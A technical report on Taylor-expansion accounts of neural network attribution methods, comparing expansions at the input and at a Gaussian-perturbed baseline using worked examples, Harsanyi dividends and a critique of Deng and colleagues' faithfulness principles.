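# Taylor Expansion Around a Gaussian-Perturbed Baseline in Neural Network Attribution

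## Attribution scores, Taylor expansions and baselines

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a trained neural network by giving each input variable, such as a pixel in an image, a number for its contribution to that output. Many of these methods in effect replace the network with a Taylor expansion, which is a polynomial built from the network's derivatives at one point, and divide the polynomial's terms among the variables. The user can choose to take the derivatives at the input itself or at a baseline, which is a reference point to compare the input with.

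*A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2020) proposed one form of the Taylor framework. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) compared attribution to deciding what each member of a coalition should be paid. A preliminary version of *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) took the derivatives at the input. When they checked their theory numerically in 2023, Deng, Zou and colleagues instead took the derivatives at a baseline made by adding random Gaussian noise to the input.

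### Scores, baselines and completeness

We treat the network as a function $f$ from $n$ input variables to one number, such as the probability of the class "cat". For an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, an attribution method assigns each variable $i$ a score $a_i$ for its contribution to $f(x)$. Scores are usually signed, positive if the variable raises the output and negative if it lowers it.

Most methods in this report use the gradient, the list of the $n$ partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$. Each partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ alone changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes all of them, so gradients take little computation even for an image with many thousands of pixels.

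The input is compared with a baseline $b = (b_1, \dots, b_n)$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify using a baseline by the way people assign blame. When people blame an event on a cause, they imagine what would have happened without that cause, and the baseline represents its absence. The paper suggests using a black image as the baseline for an image network and a vector of zeros in place of the word representations for a text network. It also advises checking that the network's output at the baseline is near zero.

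The choice of baseline matters a good deal. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) apply Integrated Gradients, whose formula follows, to $f = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, each variable scores 1/2. With the baseline $(1,0)$, the scores are 0 and 1, because $x_1$ already has its final value and only $x_2$ has to change. Both results are valid, since each explains the same output relative to a different starting point.

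A method satisfies completeness if its scores add up to the difference that the comparison is meant to explain:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = f(x) - f(b).$$

Completeness is also called "summation to delta" and, in game theory, "efficiency", as Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. It gives the scores a unit. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness grounds the size and sign of an attribution. A score of 0.2 means 0.2 units of the output difference. This matters when the output is a quantity people act on, such as the insurance premiums set by a model that Sundararajan and colleagues mention. But completeness fixes only the total. For $f = x_1x_2$ with the baseline $(0,0)$, scores of 5 and −4 would satisfy it as well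 as 1/2 and 1/2.

### The Taylor expansion in two variables

Take a function of two variables and let $d_1 = x_1 - b_1$ and $d_2 = x_2 - b_2$ be the distances from baseline to input. The second-order Taylor expansion of $f$ at $b$ is

$$f(x) = f(b) + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \tfrac{1}{2} f_{11} d_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} f_{22} d_2^2 + f_{12}\, d_1 d_2 + R,$$

where the subscripts stand for partial derivatives at $b$: $f_1$ is $\partial f/\partial x_1$, and $f_{12}$ is the rate at which that slope changes as $x_2$ moves.

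- $f(b)$ is the constant term, the output at the baseline.
- $f_1 d_1$ and $f_2 d_2$ are the first-order terms. Together with the constant they describe the flat plane that touches the function at $b$.
- $\tfrac12 f_{11} d_1^2$ and $\tfrac12 f_{22} d_2^2$ are the pure second-order terms, which account for curvature along one variable.
- $f_{12}\,d_1 d_2$ is the mixed term. It vanishes as soon as either variable sits at its baseline value.
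- $R$ is the remainder, whatever the polynomial misses.

If the third derivatives of $f$ are bounded on the line segment between $b$ and $x$, the remainder grows no faster than the cube of the distance between them. Higher-order expansions follow the same pattern with more terms. Deng and colleagues group the terms by the variables they contain. All terms in $d_1$ alone add up to the independent effect of variable 1, and all terms that contain both $d_1$ and $d_2$ add up to the interaction effect of variables 1 and 2.

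The formula uses derivatives at the expansion point $b$. The input $x$, where we evaluate the polynomial, enters only through the distances $d_1$ and $d_2$. We could instead take derivatives at $x$ and evaluate at $b$, but that would give a different polynomial, with different terms and in general a different remainder.

A quadratic function shows this exactly, because its second-order Taylor expansion has no remainder. Let $f = x_1^2 + 3x_1x_2$, with input $(2,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, so that $f(x) = 10$ and $f(b) = 0$. At the baseline both first derivatives are zero, and the expansion has two nonzero terms, 4 from the curvature in $x_1$ and 6 from the mixed term. At the input the first derivatives are 7 and 6, and expanding there and evaluating at the baseline gives $10 - 14 - 6 + 4 + 6 = 0$. Both expansions are exact, but keeping only the first-order terms would give a total attribution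 of 0 when expanding at the baseline and 20 when expanding at the input.

### Five attribution methods

**Gradient×Input** multiplies each partial derivative at the input by the value of the variable:

$$a_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

**Occlusion-1** sets one variable to its baseline value, leaves the others alone and records the drop in the output:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } b_i).$$

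The name comes from Ancona and colleagues, who adapted an older technique of covering part of an image with a grey patch. They used zero as the replacement value.

**Integrated Gradients**, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input, then multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$a_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

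Integrated gradients satisfies completeness by the fundamental theorem of calculus, since integrating the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input gives the total change in the model's output. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximates the integral.

**Expected Gradients** averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from a probability distribution $p$:

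$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_{b\sim p}\left( (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha \right).$$

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed Expected Gradients because a single baseline gives no attribution to features that match it. With a black image as the baseline, for example, a black pixel has $x_i - b_i = 0$, so its attribution is always zero. They draw the baselines from the training data. Deng and colleagues write the method with a general baseline distribution $p$ and give a normal distribution centred on the input as an example, which makes Expected Gradients closely related to the noisy baseline.

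The **Shapley value** comes from game theory. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ variables and let $x_S$ be the input with the variables in $S$ at their own values and all others at the baseline. Then

$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Big( f(x_{S\cup\{i\}}) - f(x_S) \Big).$$

The term in brackets is the amount variable $i$ adds to the output when the variables in $S$ are already present. The weight is the probability that exactly those variables come before $i$ in a random order, so the score is the average of this amount over all orders. The number of subsets in the sum doubles with each new variable, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact computation at about 20 variables.

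Applied to the quadratic above at the input $(2,1)$, the formulas give these scores:

| Method | Baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum | $f(x) - f(b)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | none in the formula; zero implied | 14 | 6 | 20 | 10 |
| Occlusion-1 | (0,0) | 10 | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| Integrated Gradients | (0,0) | 7 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected Gradients | (0,0) or (2,0), equally likely | 3.5 | 4.5 | 8 | 8 on average |
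| Shapley value | (0,0) | 7 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

Occlusion-1 overshoots by 6, the size of the mixed term, because removing either variable removes the whole interaction, so both variables get full credit for it. Gradient×Input overshoots by more because the slope at the input is steeper than the average slope between the baseline and the input. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree here, but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues give the case $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with input $(1,3)$ and baseline $(0,0)$. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change to $x_1$, which is smaller all along the path, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. They call a preference for either result somewhat subjective, which seems right.

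### Gradient×Input as an expansion at the input

Expanding at the input goes back at least to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They started from a linear classifier, where the score of a class is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network's class score is not linear in the pixels, but near a given image $I_0$ the first-order Taylor expansion approximates it with a linear function whose weights are the partial derivatives of the score at $I_0$. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative, kept the largest across the colour channels of each pixel, and displayed the result as a "saliency map". They read the map as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. A first-order expansion at the image suits this purpose well because it describes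 the effect of small changes.

Gradient×Input uses the same derivatives for a longer trip. The first-order expansion at $x$, evaluated at an arbitrary point $p$, is

$$f(p) \approx f(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\,(p_i - x_i).$$

Setting $p = 0$ and rearranging gives

$$f(x) - f(0) \approx \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

and the terms on the right are the Gradient×Input scores. So the expansion point is the input, the evaluation point is zero, and zero acts as a baseline although the formula never mentions one. Sarpong and Commey describe Gradient×Input as the first-order term of an expansion around the origin. Read literally, that would put the derivatives at zero, and in the quadratic example it would give scores of 0 and 0 instead of 14 and 6. The two readings agree when the function is linear.

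Multiplying the gradient by the input is still useful for measuring how much each variable contributes to the output. Ancona and colleagues distinguish local attribution, which describes the response to tiny changes around the input, from global attribution, which describes a variable's effect relative to a baseline. They illustrate the difference with a linear forecast of capital from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The partial derivatives are 1.05 and 10 regardless of the amounts invested. But if 1,000 goes into the first investment and 10 into the second, they contribute 1,050 and 100 to the final capital, so the first ranks higher despite its smaller derivative.

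At the zero baseline, a deep network's output may be very different from the value given by its tangent plane at the input. In one example from Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, an image classifier labels a photograph "fireboat" with a score of 0.999961, but the Gradient×Input scores over all pixels add up to $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$. When the photograph is brightened step by step from black, the score climbs steeply while the image is still very dark and flattens once brightness passes about a fifth of the original, so the gradient at full brightness is almost zero. The post also describes the plain gradient as an attribution whose baseline is a slight perturbation of the input, and calls such a baseline "too close". The same objection applies to a baseline made with a small amount of noise, wherever the output is flat around the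 input.

### Activation functions and second derivatives

A second-order expansion needs second derivatives, but many common networks have no useful ones because of their activation function, the nonlinear function they apply to each unit between linear steps. The most familiar activation function is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. Its slope is 0 for negative $z$ and 1 for positive $z$, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at $z = 0$, where it does not exist. The output of a network built from linear steps and ReLUs therefore consists of linear pieces joined at creases, and every second derivative is zero inside each piece.

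The function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ is a ReLU network, since it equals $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Starting from zero, neither variable can raise the output without the other, so any increase is a pure interaction. But the mixed term is zero at every expansion point off the line $x_1 = x_2$, so a Taylor expansion there contains no interaction.

Moving the expansion point does not remove the error caused by a kink. Sundararajan and colleagues use the one-unit network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At the input $x = 2$ every derivative is zero, so an expansion of any order predicts 1 everywhere, including at the baseline, where the true value is 0. An expansion at the baseline has slope 1 and predicts 2 at the input, where the true value is 1. Its nonzero slope shows that the variable matters, but its error is as large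 as that of the expansion at the input.

Smooth activation functions avoid the ReLU's kink. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 with derivatives of every order. It too flattens at both ends, so it can give an important variable a gradient near zero. Softplus, $\log(1+e^{z})$, is a rounded version of the ReLU. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the Taylor expansion does not apply to ReLU networks and suggest studying softplus networks to gain insight into them. A sharper softplus, $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, comes closer to the ReLU as $\beta$ grows, but its second derivative at zero is $\beta/4$, so the curvature concentrates near zero and fades elsewhere. A second-order expansion at one point therefore gives less information about the function a short distance away as the softplus approaches the ReLU. For their numerical check, Deng and colleagues trained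 sigmoid networks rather than ReLU networks, reasoning that the jumps in a ReLU network's gradient could cause large measurement errors.

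## What changes when the expansion point moves from the input to the baseline

Deng and colleagues first published the Taylor framework in 2020, covering seven attribution methods and taking the derivatives at the input. Their 2021 version covers fourteen methods and keeps the same expansion point. Their 2023 version also covers fourteen methods but moves the expansion point to the baseline. The move does not change the scores, because methods such as Occlusion-1 compute them without a Taylor expansion. It does change the terms that make up each score, and therefore some of the verdicts on the methods.

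The two earlier versions start from

$$f(b) - f(x) = g_K(x,\, b - x) + \epsilon_K,$$

where $g_K$ collects all terms up to order $K$, with derivatives at $x$, and $\epsilon_K$ is the remainder. The 2023 version starts from

$$f(x) = f(b) + \sum_{\kappa} I(\kappa) + \epsilon_K.$$

Here $\kappa = (\kappa_1, \dots, \kappa_n)$ lists the exponents of a term, so $\kappa = (2,1)$ stands for the term in $(x_1-b_1)^2(x_2-b_2)$. Written out, each term is

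$$I(\kappa) = \frac{1}{\kappa_1!\cdots\kappa_n!}\;\frac{\partial^{\,\kappa_1+\dots+\kappa_n} f(b)}{\partial x_1^{\kappa_1}\cdots\partial x_n^{\kappa_n}}\;(x_1-b_1)^{\kappa_1}\cdots(x_n-b_n)^{\kappa_n}.$$

An attribution score is a weighted sum of Taylor expansion terms, $a_i = \sum_\kappa w_{i,\kappa}\, I(\kappa)$, and the methods differ only in their weights. The expansion point matters because it determines the terms, and a weight can only be interpreted together with the term it applies to.

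Deng and colleagues give only a brief reason for the move, which is that expanding at the baseline "is more standard than the previous version". The other reasons below are reconstructions, some based on theorems that the 2023 paper proves for other purposes and some on small calculations.

### One function expanded at two points

Deng and colleagues use a toy scene classifier that recognises a study room from three objects, each either present (1) or absent (0):

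$$f = 3\,x_{\text{book}} + 2\,x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}}.$$

If the lamp is always present, two variables remain, $x_1$ for the book and $x_2$ for the desk, and the function becomes $f = 3x_1 + 2x_1x_2$. The input is $(1,1)$ and the baseline is the empty scene $(0,0)$. The output is 5 with both objects, 3 with the book alone and 0 without the book.

The first derivatives are $3 + 2x_2$ and $2x_1$, and the mixed derivative is 2 everywhere. At the baseline, the first derivatives are 3 and 0. Both distances are 1, so the independent effects are 3 and 0 and the interaction effect is 2.

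At the input, the first derivatives are 5 and 2. The distances now run from the input to the baseline and are both −1, so the terms are −5, −2 and +2. They add up to −5, which is $f(b) - f(x)$. An attribution explains $f(x) - f(b)$, so all three terms must change sign.

| Effect | Expansion at the baseline | Expansion at the input, signs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, book | 3 | 5 |
| Independent, desk | 0 | 2 |
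| Interaction, book and desk | 2 | −2 |
| Sum | 5 | 5 |

The baseline column describes building the scene from nothing. The book adds 3, the desk adds nothing by itself, and the pair adds another 2. The input column describes taking the scene apart. Removing the book takes away 5 and removing the desk takes away 2, but both amounts include the 2 that the pair adds, so the −2 corrects for counting it twice.

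This is the first good reason to prefer the baseline. Deng and colleagues define an independent effect as one that other variables do not influence. The book's 3 fits that definition, but its 5 does not, because it would drop to 3 if the desk were missing from the input.

The reversed signs are also easy to omit by mistake. Deng and colleagues' 2020 proof for Integrated Gradients ends with a minus sign in front of all the terms, but the theorem in the main text omits it. Their theorem for Gradient×Input is also missing a minus sign. It equates the score with the derivative times $b_i - x_i$, which is the negative of Gradient×Input when the baseline is zero.

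### AND patterns and Harsanyi dividends

In an expansion around the baseline, every term vanishes when any one of its variables returns to its baseline value, just as the mixed term in two variables does. Deng and colleagues call this an AND pattern. Their example is a face-recognition term in $(x_{\text{eye}}-b_{\text{eye}})^2(x_{\text{nose}}-b_{\text{nose}})(x_{\text{mouth}}-b_{\text{mouth}})$. It contributes only when eye, nose and mouth are all present, because masking any one of them (replacing it with its baseline value) makes the term zero.

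Terms in the expansion at the input also have an AND structure, but it applies to the absence of variables. Each term's factors measure how far its variables have moved from their input values, so the term vanishes if any of those variables is left unmasked. The −2 in the table applies only when both the book and the desk are masked. Most people who ask which parts of an image a network combined are asking about parts that are present.

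The contrast is greater with all three objects. At the baseline, the study-room function has two nonzero effects: 3 for the book and 2 for the trio. At the input, with signs reversed, it has seven: 5, 2 and 2 for the single objects, −2 for each of the three pairs, and +2 for the trio. These also add up to 5, but a reader would have trouble recovering the simple rule from them. For example, the desk and the lamp appear to interact, although they do nothing without a book.

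Game theorists have a name for the baseline effects. The Harsanyi dividend, which goes back to a 1963 paper by John Harsanyi on bargaining, measures what a group achieves together beyond what its smaller subgroups achieve. Let $x_T$ be the input with the variables in $T$ left alone and all others masked. The dividend of a set $S$ is

$$H(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, f(x_T).$$

For two variables, this is the output with both, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither. In the example it is $5 - 3 - 0 + 0 = 2$, the same as the interaction effect at the baseline.

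Theorem 1 of Deng and colleagues states that this always holds. If $J(S)$ is the sum of all Taylor terms at $b$ that involve exactly the variables in $S$, then $J(S) = H(S)$ for every set of two or more variables. The proof expands $f$ at $b$ and evaluates the expansion at a masked input $x_T$. Every term with a variable outside $T$ vanishes, and every other term keeps the value it had at $x$. So for every $T$,

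$$f(x_T) = f(b) + \sum_{S\subseteq T,\; S\neq\emptyset} J(S).$$

The Harsanyi dividends satisfy the same equations, which have only one solution. The equations for single variables determine the single-variable effects, the equations for pairs then determine the pair effects, and so on for larger sets.

By the same argument, the independent effect of variable $i$ is the output with only that variable present, minus the output at the baseline. So one can compute every effect in the baseline expansion from masked inputs, without derivatives, although a set of $m$ variables takes $2^m$ network evaluations.

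The masked-input formula also works where the Taylor expansion fails. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with a zero baseline, a Taylor expansion around any point off the crease $x_1=x_2$ has no mixed term, yet the Harsanyi dividend of the pair is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$, the entire output. Theorem 1 does not apply to this function because its proof assumes that the infinite Taylor series equals the network's output at every masked input. Smooth networks can also violate this assumption, as the sigmoid example below shows.

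### Occlusion-1, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value from both points

Occlusion-1 gives the book 5 and the desk 2 under either expansion. In the baseline column, these scores break down as $3+2$ and $0+2$, which counts the interaction twice, as in the earlier quadratic. In the input column, the scores are the two independent effects, and Occlusion-1 does not use the interaction of −2.

Deng et al.'s assessment of Occlusion-1 changes with the expansion point. Deng et al. (2020) wrote that the method fails to attribute the interaction terms and therefore has a large approximation error. Deng et al. (2021) classified it as a method "without feature interaction" and repeated the criticism. Deng et al. (2023) judged its approximation error acceptable but criticized it for assigning the full interaction to every variable involved.

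The 2023 verdict is the better description. Masking the desk costs 2 although the desk alone is worth nothing, so the desk's score consists entirely of interaction. A method that took no account of interactions could not produce it. Both verdicts do rest on the same fact, that the scores add up to 7 when the output difference is 5. In the baseline expansion the excess has a simple general form. An interaction among $|S|$ variables counts $|S|$ times, so the scores exceed the output difference by

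$$\sum_{|S|>1} (|S|-1)\,J(S).$$

With all three study-room objects the scores are 5, 2 and 2, and the excess is twice the trio's interaction, or 4.

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give $(4,1)$. Each variable receives its independent effect plus half the interaction, and here this rule is the same from either expansion point. It gives $3+1$ and $0+1$ at the baseline, and $5-1$ and $2-1$ at the input with the reversed terms.

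Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both treat the two endpoints alike, so swapping $x$ and $b$ changes only the sign of each score. In Integrated Gradients, the swap flips the sign of the distance but leaves the average gradient along the line unchanged. In the Shapley value, reversing any order of switching the variables from baseline to input values gives an order for switching them back. Occlusion-1 lacks this symmetry because it always removes one variable from the full input. The mirror-image method would add one variable to the baseline, and it would score the book 3 and the desk 0.

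The sharing weights themselves take only a few lines to derive. Take a single term $c\,d_1^{\kappa_1}d_2^{\kappa_2}$, where $d_i = x_i - b_i$. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line, its derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $\kappa_1\, c\,\alpha^{\kappa_1+\kappa_2-1} d_1^{\kappa_1-1}d_2^{\kappa_2}$. Integrating over $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 divides this by $\kappa_1+\kappa_2$, and multiplying by $d_1$ restores the original term. Variable 1 therefore receives the share

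$$\frac{\kappa_1}{\kappa_1+\kappa_2}.$$

For the Shapley value, variables are added in a random order, and the baseline term $J(S)$ appears only when the last variable in $S$ is added. Each variable in $S$ is equally likely to be last, so each receives $1/|S|$ of $J(S)$. Deng and colleagues get the same weight through a longer derivation that counts the subsets containing the rest of $S$.

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree on $x_1x_2$ but not on higher powers. In 2021 Deng and colleagues compared them on $x_1x_2^2 + x_1^3x_2 + x_1^2x_2x_3^2$ at the input $(10,2,1)$. Integrated Gradients gives the first two variables 1593.3 and 566.7, while the Shapley value gives each of them 1086.7. They argue that if the variables are sums of money that partners invest, Integrated Gradients fits better because larger investors deserve larger returns. For neighbouring pixels, they prefer the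 Shapley value's equal shares.

That argument needs a qualification, because the shares depend on the variables' exponents, not their values. With $x_1 = 10$ and $x_2 = 2$, both rules split the term $x_1x_2$ equally. The first variable receives a large share in the example mainly because its exponent is 3 in the largest term, $x_1^3x_2 = 2000$.

The example also shows that the 2021 paper had already partly moved the expansion point to the baseline. Its theorems expand at the input, but its worked examples set the baseline to zero and divide up the polynomial's terms as written, which are the terms of the expansion at the baseline. The final scores are still correct because the rules for dividing up the terms work for expansions at either point.

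### The three faithfulness principles

Deng and colleagues turn the framework into a test with three principles.

- **Low approximation error.** The terms that a method shares out should cover almost the whole expansion and leave only a negligible remainder.
- **No allocation to unrelated variables.** An independent effect should go only to its own variable, and an interaction effect only to the variables that take part in it.
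- **Complete allocation.** The shares of each term should add up to that term.

A method that satisfies the first and third principles satisfies completeness up to the remainder, because the shares add up to all the terms. The second principle also restricts which features can receive each term, which completeness does not. Occlusion-patch, which masks a square of pixels and gives each pixel in it the same score, breaks the second principle because a pixel can receive an interaction that involves only its neighbours.

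In 2020, Deng and colleagues asked for a low approximation error, a correct assignment of terms and an unbiased baseline, meaning one whose distance from the input is similar for all variables. A black baseline fails this requirement because white pixels lie up to 255 units from it, much farther than dark ones. The 2023 version of the list splits correct assignment into two principles and drops the baseline requirement.

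| Method | Principles failed in 2021 | Principles failed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | all three | low approximation error |
| Occlusion-1 | low approximation error, unbiased baseline, part of correct assignment | complete allocation |
| Integrated Gradients | unbiased baseline | none |
| Expected Gradients | none | none |
| Shapley value | none | none |

Integrated Gradients came to satisfy every principle because one was dropped. The framework had introduced Gaussian noise to satisfy that principle, since drawing all the distances from one distribution with a small variance keeps them similar. But in 2021 Deng and colleagues also wanted the output to be significantly lower at the baseline than at the input. They acknowledged that shifting every variable by the same constant removes the bias but usually changes the output little. The same objection can be made to a small random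 shift.

As evidence that the principles matter, Deng and colleagues compare them with two existing measures. The first, infidelity, tests whether the scores predict what happens when part of the input changes. For a random perturbation $p$ it is the expected squared error

$$\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\Big(\sum_i p_i a_i - \big(f(x) - f(x-p)\big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

On two sigmoid networks for handwritten digits, the methods that satisfy all three principles usually have lower infidelity. The other measure is the fraction of top-scoring pixels that fall inside a hand-drawn box around the object, where the number of pixels selected equals the number in the box. On photographs, the methods that satisfy all three principles do "a bit better on average".

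This is modest support, because a handful of methods, several of them closely related, is too few to determine which principle accounts for better performance. In 2020, Deng and colleagues also reported a strong positive correlation between performance and the number of principles satisfied using the older list, which suggests that the correlation does not depend much on which principles are counted. They also warn that satisfying all three principles does not make an attribution ideal.

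In the 2020 paper, Deng and colleagues tested the first principle more directly by comparing first-order with second-order attributions. Adding the second-order terms helped, lowering average infidelity from 0.48 to 0.27 on a convolutional sigmoid network and from 0.84 to 0.75 on a softplus one. Both methods took derivatives at the input, so the comparison doesn't show where to expand.

### Gradient×Input does not fit the 2023 framework as stated

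The 2023 framework defines its terms with derivatives at the baseline $b$, but Theorem 2 of Deng and colleagues equates the first-order term of variable $i$ with the Gradient×Input score, which uses the derivative at the input $x$. The proof in their appendix uses the expansion at the input described earlier. In the book-and-desk example, the framework's first-order terms are 3 and 0, while Gradient×Input gives 5 and 2.

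The mismatch also explains an odd result in the paper's numerical check on digits, where Gradient×Input has a fitting error of exactly zero on both kinds of model. With a noisy baseline and derivatives taken at that baseline, the first-order terms would differ widely from the Gradient×Input scores, whereas comparing the Gradient×Input formula with itself would give an error of zero.

A version of the theorem that respects the definitions is easy to derive for a zero baseline. Differentiating $x_1^{\kappa_1}\cdots x_n^{\kappa_n}$ with respect to $x_i$ and multiplying by $x_i$ returns the same product times $\kappa_i$. Wherever the Taylor series converges, this gives

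$$x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} = \sum_\kappa \kappa_i\, I(\kappa).$$

Gradient×Input scores a variable by multiplying each term of the baseline expansion by that variable's exponent and adding the results. The earlier quadratic $x_1^2 + 3x_1x_2$ at $(2,1)$ confirms this. Its terms are 4 and 6, so the scores are $2\cdot4 + 6 = 14$ for $x_1$ and $6$ for $x_2$. Integrated Gradients uses the same weights divided by the order of each term.

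On this reading, the verdict on Gradient×Input reverses, as it did for Occlusion-1. Gradient×Input leaves no terms out, but it counts each term of order $k$ a total of $k$ times, which violates complete allocation. Deng and colleagues reach the opposite result on both principles. Even on their own reading, it is generous to say that the method satisfies complete allocation, because the principle applies to every term and the method allocates only the first-order ones.

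The slip does not affect the theorems for Occlusion-1, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value. But it means that the 2023 framework has two expansion points, one for the methods that use only a gradient at the input and one for the rest.

### Gradient saturation and the distance to the baseline

Another argument for expanding at the baseline is saturation, the flattening that left the fireboat classifier with almost no gradient at the full photograph. For a single sigmoid $s(z)$ with input 6 and baseline 0, the output rises from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.9975 at the input, a change of 0.4975. The slope is $s(z)(1-s(z))$, which is about 0.0025 at the input and 0.25 at the baseline. Multiplying each slope by the distance of 6 gives first-order estimates of the change: 0.015 from the input and 1.5 from the baseline.

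The estimate from the input is too small by a factor of more than 30, so a variable that accounts for the whole change looks irrelevant. The estimate from the baseline is about three times too large, but this error is less harmful if the aim is to find important variables, because the estimate still shows that the variable matters.

Higher-order terms weaken this case for the baseline. The second derivative of the sigmoid is zero at 0, so the second-order estimate is still 1.5. The third-order term is −4.5, which takes the estimate to −3. Further terms make it worse, because the sigmoid has poles at $\pm\pi i$ and its Taylor series at 0 converges only for inputs less than $\pi$ from 0. The series at 6 converges at the baseline, since the nearest pole is about 6.8 away. Its early estimates are far too low, at 0.015 for first order and 0.059 for second, and it approaches the true value slowly.

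So a low-order expansion at a distant baseline detects a saturated variable but does not measure its effect. Theorem 1 does not apply here because the Taylor terms at the baseline have no finite sum, even though the masked outputs give the variable an independent effect of 0.4975.

This argument does not apply to a baseline close to the input. With $b = 5.9$, both points lie on the flat part of the curve. The output changes by 0.00026, and the first-order estimates are 0.00027 from the baseline and 0.00025 from the input. Both are accurate, but hardly anyone would ask about such a small change. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 1$ would not move the baseline far enough either. Half the draws would land above 6, where the curve is even flatter, and only about one in 740 would fall below 3, where the slope is still less than a fifth of its value at 0. Saturation is therefore a reason to use a distant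 baseline, such as a black image, but it does not support using a small Gaussian perturbation.

The two expansions also differ less when the baseline is close to the input. Suppose one draw of the noise moves the baseline in the book-and-desk example to $(0.9, 0.9)$. The expansion at the baseline then divides the output difference of 0.68 into independent effects of 0.48 and 0.18 and an interaction of 0.02. The expansion at the input, with signs reversed, gives 0.50, 0.20 and −0.02. The interaction has fallen from 40 per cent of the output difference to 3 per cent, and Occlusion-1 overshoots the output difference by only 0.02. The terms still form AND patterns and equal the Harsanyi dividends, but "masking" the book now means lowering its value from 1 to 0.9.

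## How the Gaussian baseline is generated and how well the expansion fits

Deng and colleagues say only that they generate their noisy baseline by "adding a random Gaussian perturbation on the input sample". Their 2023 paper gives neither the noise level nor the number of draws, and its appendix contains only proofs, so anyone repeating the procedure has to choose these and any other missing details.

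### The procedure

1. Put the input variables on a common scale, for example by dividing pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1.
2. Choose a noise level $\sigma$ and draw a value $\varepsilon_i$ for each variable, independently, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
3. Set $b = x + \varepsilon$.
4. Decide what to do with impossible values, such as a pixel darker than black.
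5. Compute the first and second derivatives of $f$ at $b$.
6. Multiply them by the distances $d_i = x_i - b_i$ to form the Taylor terms. Without clipping, $d_i = -\varepsilon_i$.
7. Divide the terms among the variables with the weights of the chosen attribution method.
8. To average over several baselines, repeat from step 2 and take the mean of the scores.

For the quadratic $x_1^2 + 3x_1x_2$ at the input $(2,1)$, a draw of $\varepsilon = (0.1, -0.2)$ gives the baseline $(2.1, 0.8)$. The output is 10 at the input and 9.45 at the baseline, so the scores must add up to 0.55. The first derivatives at the baseline are 6.6 and 6.3, and the distances from the baseline to the input are −0.1 and 0.2. The first-order terms are −0.66 and 1.26, the curvature term is 0.01 and the mixed term is −0.06, which add up to 0.55. Integrated Gradients splits the mixed term equally and gives scores of −0.68 and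 1.23. The first score is negative, although raising $x_1$ raises the output, because this draw put the baseline value of $x_1$ above its input value.

The value of $\sigma$ is meaningful only relative to the scale chosen in step 1. Noise of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 is equivalent to 25.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. Many image networks also subtract a mean from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.25, noise of 0.1 added after the division changes the brightness by only 0.025.

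The effect of a large $\sigma$ on the baseline depends on how the program handles values outside the valid pixel range. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) add Gaussian noise to a photograph and truncate the result to that range. They point out that this baseline approaches a uniformly random image as $\sigma$ grows, which is true if the program redraws every value that falls outside the range. If it moves those values to the nearest limit, a very large $\sigma$ produces a random pattern of pure black and pure white.

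Either way, the noise no longer has mean zero. Most pixels of a white digit on a black background are black, and a black pixel can only get brighter. Redrawing out-of-range values raises a black pixel by $0.8\sigma$ on average. Clipping them to the limit leaves about half of the black pixels unchanged, and those pixels score zero because every term that involves them has their distance from the baseline as a factor. Deng and colleagues do not mention clipping, and the calculations below assume none.

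### Noise around the input, around the data and along a path

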